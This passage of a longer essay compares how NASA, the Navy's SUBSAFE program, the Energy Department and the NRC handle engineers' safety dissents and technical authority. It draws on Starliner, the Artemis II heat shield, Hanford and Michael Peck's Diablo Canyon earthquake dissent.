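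The Columbia board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify launch readiness. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

One of the board's models was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force. The board credited these checks with a launch failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The gap is weak evidence that independent checking works, because the two groups of launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

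### What NASA built

NASA moved quickly, which worried Congress. At a House Committee on Science hearing in September 2003, recorded in *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), chairman Sherwood Boehlert complained that NASA was advertising safety changes that did not seem to address the board's findings.

In January 2005 NASA set up a system close to the board's design. The chief engineer gave named engineers "warrants" over particular systems or disciplines, and each warrant holder set the standards in that area and ruled on waivers. The arrangement lasted about a year, until Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, moved the authority to the field centres. A program's chief engineer now answers to the centre's engineering organisation instead of the program manager, and the program does not pay the engineer's salary.

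A good argument for the change was that a few warrant holders had to rely on other people for analysis, whereas the centres have the laboratories and the staff. But a centre also has an interest in keeping its big programs going, because they bring it work.

The 2021 version of NASA's project management rules names three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. A decision that leaves a safety risk in place goes through several steps.

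1. The relevant technical authorities must formally agree, on technical grounds, that the risk is acceptable.
2. The program manager must accept the risk, and the people exposed to it, or someone who speaks for them, must consent.
3. If a technical authority and the manager disagree, each takes the dispute up their own chain, level by level, as far as the administrator.
4. The manager may go ahead in the meantime, after telling the next level up.

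The last step is the biggest departure from the naval reactors program, where a letter cannot go out until the dispute is over.

Any team member who disagrees with a decision can also file a formal dissenting opinion rather than support it. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send the paper to the next level of management for a ruling. The dissenter gets the ruling in writing and can keep appealing, up to the administrator.

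NASA's process is better than the NRC's because the manager who made the disputed decision does not rule on the dissent, but worse because it does not guarantee a panel of independent experts. The NRC could usefully copy the joint statement of facts, since it would show early on whether the two sides disagree about data or about how much risk to take.

### Two overrides with an escape route

In October 2003, before NASA had set up any of this, two of its specialists in space medicine and living conditions declined to endorse sending a new crew to the International Space Station. Equipment that monitored air, water and radiation was deteriorating, as was some of the exercise and medical equipment. With the shuttles grounded, there was little room to send spares. Managers sent the crew anyway, partly because the astronauts could leave in a docked Russian capsule if conditions got worse. The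 crew finished its six months and came home safely.

The specialists got a fuller hearing than Columbia's engineers did, because they had put their objections on the record and managers had discussed them. But the managers who accepted the risk were also responsible for keeping the station running. Under the Columbia board's design, leaving a technical standard unmet would have required a waiver from someone outside the program.

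The new system faced a harder test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off small ramps on its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could inspect the shuttle in orbit and shelter in the space station if they found damage, so the foam threatened the vehicle more than the people. The two officials recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, and Discovery flew safely.

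Griffin's reasoning was sensible. His decision also showed that NASA's technical authorities can refuse to agree to a launch but cannot stop it.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024, on a test flight planned to last about eight days. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not dock until the crew and controllers recovered four of them. Ground tests later showed that a Teflon part could swell with heat and block the propellant, but nobody knew how much the thrusters could fire before they weakened. Boeing promised publicly and privately that it could bring the astronauts home safely, according to Fortune (2024).

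On 24 August NASA polled its organisations, including the three technical authorities and four centre directors. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024) reported that all of them chose to bring the Starliner capsule back empty. Even the program that had paid for Starliner agreed. Officials told SpaceNews that the decision had been very close. NASA (2024) cited uncertainty and a "lack of expert concurrence", so disagreement among the experts counted against carrying the crew. This is the right default, but NASA could follow it only because a SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts home, in March 2025.

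Formal dissent played little part in the Starliner decision. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that about ten days before the decision, officials answered rumours of formal dissents by pointing out that there was no decision yet to dissent from. A process that starts only once a decision is made is of little use to an engineer during the weeks of argument before it. The NRC's non-concurrence process has a similar limit, because it requires a draft to object to.

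NASA's investigators, who interviewed 66 people, later found that the summer had been much worse than it looked. The program manager had told reporters that the discussions were tense but not a "yelling screaming kind of meeting". The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes an interviewee who remembered yelling. Another said that opposing the optimists felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some staff thought that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Twenty-one years earlier, Columbia's engineers had also had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

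SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists among the findings unclear decision authority and leaders whom staff saw as dismissive of dissent. NASA's outside safety panel argued that declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made clear who was in charge of decisions about the crew. Yet *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* (Tribou, 2025) notes that the same panel's previous annual report had commended NASA's handling of the mission. Outside reviewers can miss a lot when they depend on what managers tell them.

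Starliner's crewed launch is stronger evidence against NASA's system than its return is in the system's favour. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk without establishing whether they could withstand the heat. That decision should have required its technical authorities' agreement. The root causes that investigators identified suggest why this check was weak. Under a fixed-price contract for a service, NASA had limited its involvement in the design and lacked the data to judge it. Technical authorities in that position can reject the supplier's work or trust it, but they can't check it.

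The program was also under pressure. In the five years before the flight, a planned launch was no more than six months away for 41 months. NASA admitted in February 2026 that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions, and it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

During the empty capsule's descent, a different thruster failed and left only one backup on that axis. If the backup had failed too, any crew aboard would have died. The capsule landed safely, so the failure doesn't prove astronauts would have been harmed, but it supports the decision not to put them aboard. In June 2026 NASA still had no firm date for the next flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

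### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2022 the Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, with unexpected damage to its heat shield. Charred material had broken away instead of wearing down evenly. NASA investigated with an independent review team and then decided to fly four astronauts on Artemis II with a nearly identical shield and a gentler path through the atmosphere. A different shield would have meant more delay. *Artemis II's last test*, in National Geographic, reports that Howard Hu, the Orion program manager, still expected the shield to lose some charred material, though less than before.

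The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert. In The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*, he argued that NASA should never have launched because it did not understand the shield's risks well enough. In a story carried by KEYT, Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had served on the independent review team, called the shield "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts. According to the story, though, he was among those who believed the mission was safe.

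In January 2026, a month after becoming administrator, Jared Isaacman arranged for the two men to meet the engineers who had investigated the damage. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* quotes an account in which he opened the meeting by saying he had reviewed the data and accepted the decision to fly. Camarda therefore got an explanation of the decision but no chance to change it. Few agencies give outside critics that much access, but NASA had released the review team's report only with heavy redactions, according to *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, which made it hard for anyone else to judge the argument. As a former employee, Camarda also could not use the formal dissent process.

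Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down safely on 10 April. One safe flight is very weak evidence about the odds of failure, since even a heat shield with a 90% chance of failing would survive one flight in ten. The condition of the returned shield is much better evidence, and NASA was assessing the hardware after the flight. If the shield lost about as much material as the engineers predicted, their model deserves more trust than Camarda gave it.

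### One person with two jobs

In May 2026 NASA (2026) announced that Amit Kshatriya, its associate administrator, would also serve as chief engineer, and that the directorates that run missions would report to the administrator. The agency said the change would protect the independence of engineering decisions. This may help, because the chief engineer now has a higher rank and the people responsible for meeting launch dates report to someone else.

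The change also removes a step from the appeal process. An engineer who disagreed with the chief engineer could once appeal to the associate administrator, but one person now holds both jobs. Kshatriya also sat beside Isaacman at the heat shield meeting, so he is not distant from decisions to fly. NASA's safety panel had already warned that staff losses and budget pressure could weaken independent technical authority, according to New Space Economy's *NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman Workforce Message Signals a Mission-Centered Agency Realignment* (2026). NASA could fix the appeal process cheaply by sending engineering disputes that reach Kshatriya to its independent Engineering and Safety Center for a written opinion before the administrator rules.

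### SUBSAFE

The Navy began SUBSAFE in June 1963, two months after the loss of Thresher and the 129 people aboard. The program's only purpose is to keep the sea out of the hull and make sure a crew can recover if flooding starts. It does not cover fires, weapons or the reactor. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could dive until it had recertified the vessel.

Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning a record of a measurement, test or inspection that someone else can verify. This includes an X-ray of a weld or a chemical analysis that inspectors can trace to a particular bolt, but not an experienced engineer's opinion that the bolt is fine. A sound part fails if its records are missing. This rule is expensive, but it means the Navy doesn't have to decide whose opinion to trust.

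The Navy divides the work among three groups:

- The program manager answers for the submarine's cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether a departure from them is acceptable.
- The safety and quality office checks the evidence and audits both the submarines and the organisations that build and repair them.

A program manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs the agreement of both the technical authority and the office that verifies compliance. NASA's shuttle program, by contrast, held all of these powers itself.

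SUBSAFE has a strong safety record. The Navy lost 16 submarines to noncombat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 20 more by now, so luck cannot explain the difference, but better steel, designs and training probably explain part of it.

The system is vulnerable to false records. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a Tacoma, Washington, foundry that cast steel for submarine hulls, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches over about three decades. She pleaded guilty in 2021. Separate offices did not catch her for years because they relied on the same test results. The obvious protection is to retest a random sample of parts in a laboratory the supplier does not control.

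### The Energy Department

The Energy Department owns nuclear weapons plants, laboratories and waste sites, but contractors run nearly all of them. The department adopted its own process for differing professional opinions in 2006 and rewrote it in 2011. The process covers only technical issues involving the environment, safety and health, so it is narrower than the NRC's. It matters more to contractors' employees, who do most of the department's technical work.

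The larger difference is that the Energy Department has a stake in how its dissents are decided. Its officials rule on dissents about facilities that the department owns, pays for and has promised to finish, whereas an NRC dissent usually concerns a plant that belongs to a utility.

The department also copied part of the technical authority idea. In 2004 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board pressed it to learn from the Columbia accident, and the department then named central technical authorities, who have a say over exemptions from nuclear safety requirements. These were very senior officials who also oversaw programs. The arrangement resembles the top of the naval reactors program, but the officials lack the hundreds of engineers who work under that program's leaders.

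The best-known dispute at an Energy Department site, over the Hanford waste treatment plant in Washington State, did not go through the formal process. In July 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager at the contractor URS, gave project managers a list of about 50 unresolved problems. He was especially worried that mixers in the plant's tanks would let plutonium settle and flammable gas build up, a question the project was about to declare closed. URS took him off the project within days and denied retaliating.

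After an investigation, the Safety Board concluded in 2011 that the project's culture discouraged technical dissent. In 2012 the department stopped work on parts of the plant because of unresolved technical problems, including mixing. URS paid Tamosaitis $4.1 million in 2015 to settle his lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing. He was right that the question was still open, but it took an outside board to get the department to act, and he lost his job. A formal filing might have given him a written answer, but it could not have made URS keep him on the project.

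### Who pays, who waives and who hears the appeal

| Version | Who pays the technical authority | Who may waive a requirement | Where an appeal ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Columbia board's design | NASA headquarters | Only the technical authority | Not specified |
| NASA since 2006 | NASA, outside the program's budget | The authority responsible for the requirement | The administrator |
| SUBSAFE | The Navy, separately from the program | The technical authority, with the verifying office's agreement | Senior Navy officials |
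| Energy Department | The department | Line officials, with a central technical authority's involvement | Senior department officials |

Technical authorities need to be paid independently of the programs they oversee, but that doesn't achieve much alone. NASA's technical authorities were not paid by the Starliner program, and they still let a crew fly on thrusters that nobody had properly qualified. They lacked information that Boeing had, and a bigger budget would have helped only if the contract had also given NASA access to the design.

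The power to waive requirements matters more. When a SUBSAFE record is missing, the submarine stays uncertified unless the technical authority and the verifying office both agree to an exception, so a manager in a hurry must persuade both. At NASA, a manager can proceed while higher officials consider the dispute, and the final decision belongs to an administrator who wants the mission to fly.

NASA, the Navy and the Energy Department all send the last appeal to someone who also cares about the schedule. This is probably unavoidable, since somebody has to weigh safety against everything else. The Navy makes that person's job easier by asking only whether the evidence meets a written requirement. At NASA, Griffin had to judge how likely foam was to break off, and Isaacman had to judge how a heat shield would behave, while their own experts disagreed.

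## The Diablo Canyon earthquake dissent

In July 2013 Michael Peck, who had spent five years as the NRC's lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a DPO recommending that both reactors shut down. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had reported that three nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its main earthquake limit allowed, and Peck argued that PG&E had not shown that the safety equipment would keep working. The NRC rejected the dissent in May 2014 and his appeal that September. Peck and the agency largely agreed about the earthquakes but disagreed about which of the plant's three earthquake calculations PG&E had to use for the three faults.

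### Three earthquakes in one licence

Every US reactor has a safe shutdown earthquake, the strongest shaking that could credibly occur at its site. The equipment that holds in the coolant, shuts the reactor down and limits radiation releases has to keep working afterwards. Engineers often describe the shaking by its peak ground acceleration, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity.

Peck traced how the plant's earthquake limits were set in his 42-page *Differing Professional Opinion*, filed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. PG&E first studied the known faults around the site. The worst cases, a magnitude 7.25 earthquake on a fault 20 miles away and a magnitude 6.75 aftershock of a large San Andreas earthquake, would produce ground acceleration of about 0.2 g at the site. PG&E called this the design earthquake. It then doubled the figure to 0.4 g, and the regulators accepted this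 "double design earthquake" as equivalent to the safe shutdown earthquake.

While PG&E was building the plant, oil company geoscientists found the Hosgri fault a few miles offshore. PG&E argued that the fault was not "capable", the regulators' term for one that has moved recently enough to matter for seismic design. The NRC disagreed and in 1976 added a US Geological Survey report to its safety review. As a compromise, PG&E kept the double design earthquake and wrote a separate evaluation to show that the plant could shut down after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the Hosgri, which would shake the plant at 0.75 g.

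The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let PG&E use more lenient assumptions in the Hosgri evaluation. Peck compared the three calculations in a 2011 paper, now part of the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*.

| Evaluation | Peak ground acceleration | Purpose in the licence application | Damping assumed for the reactor coolant loop | Loads added to the earthquake |
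|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design earthquake | 0.2 g | Strongest shaking reasonably expected in the plant's life | 1% | Weight, pressure, heat |
| Double design earthquake | 0.4 g | Safe shutdown earthquake | 1% | Weight, pressure, a ruptured coolant pipe |
| Hosgri evaluation | 0.75 g | Answer to an NRC question | 4% | Weight, pressure |

Damping describes how quickly a vibrating structure loses energy, and is given as a percentage of the amount that would stop the structure from oscillating. The more damping engineers assume, the less stress they calculate. PG&E also reduced the assumed Hosgri shaking by up to about 20 percent for some structures, and analyzed only the equipment needed for one way of shutting down the reactor.

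These choices can matter more than the size of the earthquake. In his *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer* (2015), Peck gave the example of the plant's replacement steam generators. PG&E's engineers calculated that the shaking at the generators would peak at 8.0 g in the double design earthquake but 5.0 g in the larger Hosgri earthquake. For some other equipment, the Hosgri earthquake was the harder test.

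According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a licensing board found after a contested hearing that the plant would withstand an earthquake on the Hosgri fault, and an appeal board agreed. The first reactor got its operating licence in 1984, on condition that PG&E restudy the earthquake hazard. PG&E did so in its Long Term Seismic Program, which used a magnitude 7.2 Hosgri earthquake. When the NRC accepted the results in 1991, it wrote that the plant's seismic basis would remain "the original design basis plus the Hosgri evaluation basis". This left open how to treat a newly discovered fault, which became an issue when PG&E later found one.

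### From the Shoreline fault to the dissent

In November 2008 PG&E told the NRC that it had found a line of small earthquakes just offshore, along what was later named the Shoreline fault. By the end of 2009 it had placed the fault 300 metres from the plant's seawater intake and 600 metres from the reactor buildings. PG&E said shaking from the fault would stay within the limits of the Long Term Seismic Program. NRC researchers agreed in April 2009, and in its cover letter the agency also said that the current licensing basis covered the fault. Peck later told the DPO panel that the project manager who wrote the letter had relied on unverified statements from PG&E.

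In September 2010 Peck and his fellow inspector noticed that the predicted shaking exceeded the double design earthquake, and that the Long Term Seismic Program was not part of the design basis. They asked their regional office to record the matter as unresolved, but the office refused. PG&E repeatedly declined to evaluate whether the equipment would still work. A PG&E vice president told the inspectors that the NRC had agreed to judge new findings only against the Long Term Seismic Program, and that this agreement had accidentally been left out of the plant's records.

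PG&E sent its full study in January 2011. Peck recommended enforcement action in February, and by August the NRC had accepted an important part of his case, telling its inspectors that PG&E had to compare the new information with all three earthquakes, using each one's own assumptions. In October PG&E finally evaluated its equipment and declared it fit because the new shaking was weaker than the Hosgri shaking. It also applied for a licence amendment that would make the Hosgri evaluation the safe shutdown earthquake. At the NRC's request, PG&E sent more than 300 pages showing where the Hosgri method departed from the agency's review standards.

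Peck thought PG&E's evaluation avoided the real test, and in January 2012 he refused to concur in an inspection report that accepted it. The agency cited PG&E for failing to evaluate the equipment a year earlier, but treated the later evaluation as good enough for the time being.

Peck left the plant in September 2012, when the NRC reassigned him. The next month the agency concluded that the Shoreline fault would shake the plant no harder than the Hosgri fault would, and told PG&E by letter to add the Shoreline to the safety analysis report as "a lesser included case" of the Hosgri evaluation. PG&E withdrew its amendment request after the agency asked it to. Peck wrote that he had no opportunity to comment on the October letter, although his questions had done much to prompt it.

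### Peck's argument

PG&E's 2011 study supplied the figures on which Peck relied. The percentages are simple ratios of the peak accelerations.

| Source of shaking | Peak ground acceleration | Compared with the double design earthquake | Compared with the Hosgri evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Osos fault | 0.60 g | 150% | 80% |
| Shoreline fault | 0.62 g | 155% | 83% |
| San Luis Bay fault | 0.70 g | 175% | 93% |

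His argument had six premises:

1. In its approved safety analysis report, PG&E named the double design earthquake as the safe shutdown earthquake and said that it covered the capable faults within 75 miles. The Hosgri was the only exception.
2. PG&E had now found that three other faults within that distance could shake the plant harder than 0.4 g.
3. The safety analysis therefore no longer showed what NRC rules required, and PG&E had to correct it promptly.
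4. Moving the new faults into the Hosgri evaluation would change an approved method, which requires a licence amendment. PG&E had asked for an amendment and had not received one.
5. In the meantime, PG&E could run the reactors only if the safety equipment was "operable", meaning able to do its job under the conditions in the licensing basis. A comparison with the Hosgri evaluation could not show this, because that evaluation was often the easier test.
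6. The plant's operators must treat equipment as inoperable if they cannot show that it is operable, and for this equipment the licence then requires a shutdown.

The fifth premise needed the most engineering. NRC guidance let a plant's owner judge operability with a calculation other than the approved one, provided that it did not make equipment look stronger than the approved calculation did. Parts that contain the reactor's coolant also had to meet the stress limits in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for pressure vessels.

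Peck gave the example of a pipe weld with a calculated bending load of 120,000 units and a code limit of 200,000. If the whole load came from the earthquake and grew in proportion to the ground acceleration, a Shoreline earthquake would raise it to 186,000, which is within the limit, but a San Luis Bay earthquake would raise it to 210,000, which is over. The real calculation is more complicated, but the example shows why Peck wanted PG&E to calculate the loads for each fault and each part.

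Peck expected many parts to fail. According to him, PG&E's staff had told the inspectors in December 2010 that the Shoreline shaking was too strong to pass under the double design method. The calculations for the replacement reactor heads had also left little margin. Both are weaker evidence than a full set of calculations, but under the operability rules PG&E had to show that the equipment would work, so Peck did not have to prove that it would fail.

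Peck also gave the panel a precedent. In 2009 the owner of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee found an error in a flood calculation, and the corrected flood level exceeded the design basis. The NRC cited the owner for failing to report the problem and issued two findings about the plant's flood procedures. The agency could answer that Diablo Canyon already had an accepted evaluation for stronger shaking. It is still fair to ask why the stronger earthquake led to a note in the safety analysis report instead of enforcement, as the higher flood had.

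### The agency's answer

The panel accepted the Hosgri evaluation as a safe shutdown earthquake for the plant, according to an email Peck sent after the appeal. That removes his first premise, because the plant would then already have an approved limit of 0.75 g, and the estimated ground motion from all three faults is below it. The panel's reading has some support. Before the plant was licensed, NRC staff wrote in a safety review that they considered the Hosgri the safe shutdown earthquake, and in 2014 they described all three earthquakes as part of the design basis.

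Peck replied that staff reviews explain a licensing decision but do not set the licensing basis, and that PG&E's approved application had stated the opposite. He also said that if both earthquakes were part of the design basis, the plant had to pass both tests in full, so passing the Hosgri test could not excuse it from the other. This second point is strong because nobody had shown that the plant could pass the double design test with the new shaking. Peck added that the panel had relied on changes PG&E made to its safety analysis report in 2013, after the dispute began and without an amendment.

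No one contested the second premise, that the faults could produce ground motion above 0.4 g. On the third and fourth, the agency found that PG&E and the staff had followed the proper procedure for deciding whether a change needed an amendment.

The agency and Peck gave different reasons for the withdrawal of the amendment request. Peck said that NRC reviewers had found that the Hosgri method did not meet their standards for a safe shutdown earthquake. In notes from late 2014, NRC staff wrote that the amendment request had become unnecessary because the agency had asked all plants to restudy their earthquake risks after the 2011 Fukushima accident. According to an NRC meeting note from June 2012, staff sought approval to propose a withdrawal "based solely on" the post-Fukushima request for new studies. Both accounts may be true. Either way, the agency avoided a formal ruling on the question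 Peck was raising, which was whether the Hosgri method was acceptable for other faults.

The agency's best argument was about the fifth premise. In response to Peck's non-concurrence, staff had written that the strength of the ground motion and the assumed damping are linked, so engineers cannot take one from a new study and the other from an old one. A structure that shakes harder usually loses energy faster. If PG&E combined 0.7 g of shaking with 1 percent damping, the result would be what staff called "not technically justified" and would probably overstate the stress. The Hosgri evaluation already dealt with strong shaking, so its assumptions were a better match.

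Peck agreed with the staff that the Hosgri assumptions were more consistent with the new ground motions. He thought this was a reason to approve an amendment or grant an exemption, but that PG&E could not proceed without one of these. An amendment would have required the agency to check the method against its own standards and give the public a chance to ask for a hearing.

The last premise, that the plant had to shut down, depended on the fifth, so it failed too. Eric Leeds, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, issued the decision on 29 May 2014. Peck appealed on 23 June, and Mark Satorius, the executive director for operations, rejected the appeal on 9 September. Satorius supported the panel's conclusions and found no immediate or significant safety concern. NEI Nuclear Notes (2014), an industry blog, quoted him reminding Peck that they had agreed on this point when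 they met in July. Satorius also said the case showed the need for clearer guidelines on how all plants should handle changes in estimates of natural hazards.

Peck had the better reading of the documents. PG&E had itself applied for an amendment, and the agency had said in 2011 that the new shaking must be compared with all three earthquakes. In November 2012, the agency also instructed PG&E on what to do if its post-Fukushima study gave shaking stronger than the double design earthquake, which would be an odd benchmark if the Hosgri evaluation had replaced it. PG&E used the same benchmark in its *2015 Seismic Hazard Reevaluation Report* (2015). But the agency had good engineering reasons to think the plant could keep running safely while the paperwork was sorted out. Publicly granting an exemption and explaining those reasons would have respected both points, but it would also have exposed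 the agency to a hearing and to the charge that it was bending its rules for a plant with determined opponents.

### Which questions were about earthquakes

After the panel began to form, Peck told the official who managed the dissent program that his DPO was "really not about seismic technical issues". He had assumed that every earthquake study was correct, and he said the same argument could apply to floods or emergency cooling. Much of the outside coverage missed this. *Regulators reject call for nuke plant shutdown* (Blood, 2014) reported Peck's statement that no one knew whether the equipment could withstand strong shaking from the faults. This was accurate, but Peck was complaining about a missing calculation, and readers could easily take his statement for a warning about a newly found hazard.

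| Question | Type | Outcome by September 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard could the three faults shake the plant? | Earthquake science | Both sides used PG&E's figures |
| Which damping suits stronger shaking? | Engineering | Staff favoured the Hosgri values, and Peck partly agreed |
| Is the Hosgri evaluation a safe shutdown earthquake? | Licence | The panel said yes |
| Did adding the Shoreline fault to it need an amendment? | Licence | The agency said no |
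| Was the equipment operable? | Licence and engineering | The agency said yes, using the Hosgri comparison |
| Would the coolant system meet code limits under the double design method? | Engineering | No answer, according to Peck |
| Was there an immediate danger? | Safety | Both sides said no |

The process therefore decided what the licence required and did not test the earthquake science. This was the right division of work, since a DPO panel with one or two specialists is poorly equipped to judge how faults behave. A written standard also let an inspector without a background in seismology challenge the staff. After 2014, the dispute over how strong the shaking could be continued through a different process.

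The outcome was weak because it left the code question unanswered. PG&E could have answered it by running the calculation with both the old damping values and the new ones. If the parts had passed both times, Peck's recommendation to shut down the plant would have lost most of its force. If they had failed only with the old values, everyone would have known how much depended on the change of method. The director could have ordered this work and still rejected the dissent.

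*Diablo Canyon Power Plant seismic safety reports*, on PG&E's website, summarises the company's 2011 study as showing that the largest credible earthquake would not exceed the plant's seismic design basis. Peck used the same study to show that three faults exceeded it. The conclusions differ because they depend on the choice of benchmark, and each is true if one accepts the view of the Hosgri evaluation behind it.

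### Peck's published response

On 15 September 2014, six days after losing the appeal, Peck published a *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*. He wrote that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations, and he agreed that he had not identified an immediate or significant safety issue. But he still believed that PG&E was operating outside its design basis. He compared the situation to Fukushima, where an expert had warned in 2004 that the sea wall was too low. That problem had not seemed urgent either, because a large tsunami was thought unlikely, but one came in 2011.

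His criticism soon became sharper. In October he told Satorius by email that the violations were continuing and did affect safety. In the January 2015 letter to Senator Boxer, he said that the agency had been more interested in justifying its past decisions than in answering his specific concerns. The letter is compatible with his earlier summary, since an agency can hear someone carefully and still not answer a particular point. The letter probably better reflects what he thought of the result, and the summary what he thought of the hearing.

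### The panel's independence

Peck had some say over the panel. The program manager told him that the agency was considering Clifford Munson, who had seismic expertise. Peck objected that Munson worked in the same division as the seismologist who had most shaped the staff's position. He said that she had also made allegations about him to the inspector general, who had cleared him. The agency dropped Munson and proposed Brittain Hill, who belonged to the same division. Peck pointed this out but accepted the panel as long as the seismologist had no part in the review. The chair, Michael Case, came from the research office, and the third member, Rudolph Bernhard, came from a region that did not oversee Diablo Canyon.

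Case also let Peck edit the summary of issues, and the panel adopted his version almost unchanged. That gave Peck more control over the question than many litigants have. The panel interviewed staff who disagreed with him and obtained information it needed from PG&E, although PG&E had the most to lose if the panel agreed with Peck.

The process was weaker above the panel, which reported to Leeds. His office had written the 2009 letter, agreed to the 2012 position and asked PG&E to withdraw its amendment request. If the panel had sided with Peck, Leeds would have had to reverse his own office and explain why it had let the reactors run for years. Satorius was more distant from the dispute, but nobody outside the agency's management ever had to read the licence and say what it meant.

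### Fourteen months

The agency accepted Peck's filing on 31 July 2013 and took 302 days to decide it, with four extensions. Its goal was 120 days. Its stated reasons for the delay included staff leave, the October government shutdown, the complexity of the issue, a wait for information from PG&E and an added peer review. The panel alone took about seven months, against a goal of 70 days. In November Case wrote to Peck that he would work on the filing when he had free time, which he said was "almost impossible" in his office.

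The appeal took 77 days, within the agency's limit of 80. The whole case took 417 days from filing to final answer, about as long as the Architzel dispute over sump debris five years earlier, which took 410. The reactors ran throughout, so the delay cost PG&E little, but it could have mattered a great deal to the public if Peck had been right about the equipment.

Full-time reviewers, which the NRC promised in 2026, would have helped here. A limit of 21 business days would probably have been too short. Case remarked that the plant had about 45 years of history to read, and a panel with so little time would have been tempted to accept the staff's summary, which Peck was disputing.

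### Secrecy and the press

The agency kept the filing confidential during its review. Managers told staff to call Peck "the DPO submitter" and to avoid "hallway talk", which protected him from gossip and kept attention on his argument. But the confidentiality also prevented the public from learning that an NRC inspector had recommended closing the plant. The Associated Press obtained the filing and reported on it in August 2014, thirteen months after Peck submitted it.

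Someone who knew where to look could have found most of the argument in Peck's filing before the news report. A public version of his 2012 non-concurrence already existed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) included the same objection to PG&E's operability evaluation in correspondence with Representative Lois Capps that January. The news report added that Peck had recommended a shutdown and that his recommendation was still unanswered.

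The report also changed the agency's behaviour. Senator Boxer promised a hearing, and NRC emails show staff preparing to release the case file before Satorius had ruled, although they normally waited until a case had closed. The program manager let Peck choose whether to keep the file private, and he chose to publish it. The reactor office found nothing to redact, and the eight documents went online on 10 September, the day after the decision. Since the agency could release the whole file so quickly, the main justification for keeping it private was the wish to finish deliberating first, which is reasonable for a review of a few weeks but weak for one that lasted more than a year.

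PG&E sent the state and the NRC a new seismic study on the same day, and the Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), a nuclear watchdog group, drew attention to the timing in Senate testimony. The emails suggest a more ordinary explanation for the agency's timing, because in late August Satorius was already hoping to decide by about 5 or 8 September. The timing was still awkward, because the agency had spent fourteen months ruling on figures that PG&E was about to replace. PG&E now thought that the Shoreline fault was longer and capable of a stronger earthquake than it had assumed in 2011, though it still expected such an earthquake to be less severe for the plant than the one assumed in the Hosgri evaluation.

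After the DPO documents were released, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, asked a federal court in October 2014 to review the changes to the safety analysis report. An NRC employee noted that the filing seemed to draw on those documents. The group also petitioned the agency, objecting to the treatment of the Shoreline fault as a lesser case of the Hosgri. The agency was still handling the petition in 2017, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017).

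### How the agency treated Peck

The agency moved Peck from Diablo Canyon in September 2012, eight months after his non-concurrence and ten months before the DPO. By 2013 he was teaching reactor technology at the agency's training centre. He listed the move in his filing without calling it a punishment. The timing looks suspicious, but the agency moves resident inspectors regularly so they don't grow too close to a plant, and he had been there five years.

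The inspector general complaint is more troubling. If Peck's account is right, a colleague who disagreed with him in a technical argument accused him of misconduct over it, and Peck had to be cleared before he could continue as an ordinary dissenter. The NRC's rules against reprisal would not easily cover such a complaint, because employees must also be free to report misconduct.

After the appeal, the agency treated Peck well. Satorius met him again in October 2014 and thanked him for identifying several areas where the agency needed to improve, and the program manager arranged a certificate of appreciation. Peck thanked Satorius in an email that also listed the violations for which he wanted the agency to take enforcement action.

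That December, before a Senate hearing, Allison Macfarlane, the NRC's chairman, asked to meet two of the agency's seismic experts. Her questions included how the Hosgri earthquake fitted into the licensing basis, and what Peck meant when he said that a smaller earthquake could put more force on the equipment than a larger one.

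## Does a dissent process need a written technical standard?

Michael Peck could challenge the NRC over Diablo Canyon because the plant's licence gave him written limits to cite, though the agency disagreed with him about which limit applied. Many dissenters have no such limits. A written standard helps, but a dissenter in another NRC case helped to change the rules without one, and a dissenter in a third lost despite having one.

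### The argument for requiring a standard

The case for requiring a codified standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers can settle a dispute only if they have a criterion for deciding which side is right.
2. A criterion that reviewers choose during the dispute is just another opinion.
3. When there are only opinions, the person with the power to decide follows their own, and that person is normally a manager.
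4. Without a standard that predates the dispute, a dissent process therefore returns the choice to the managers it was meant to check.

The argument fits the NRC's process fairly well, because the head of the office that took the disputed position normally decides the dissent. A written limit makes it harder to override a dissent, because the manager has to explain why the limit doesn't apply. But each of the argument's premises is too strong.

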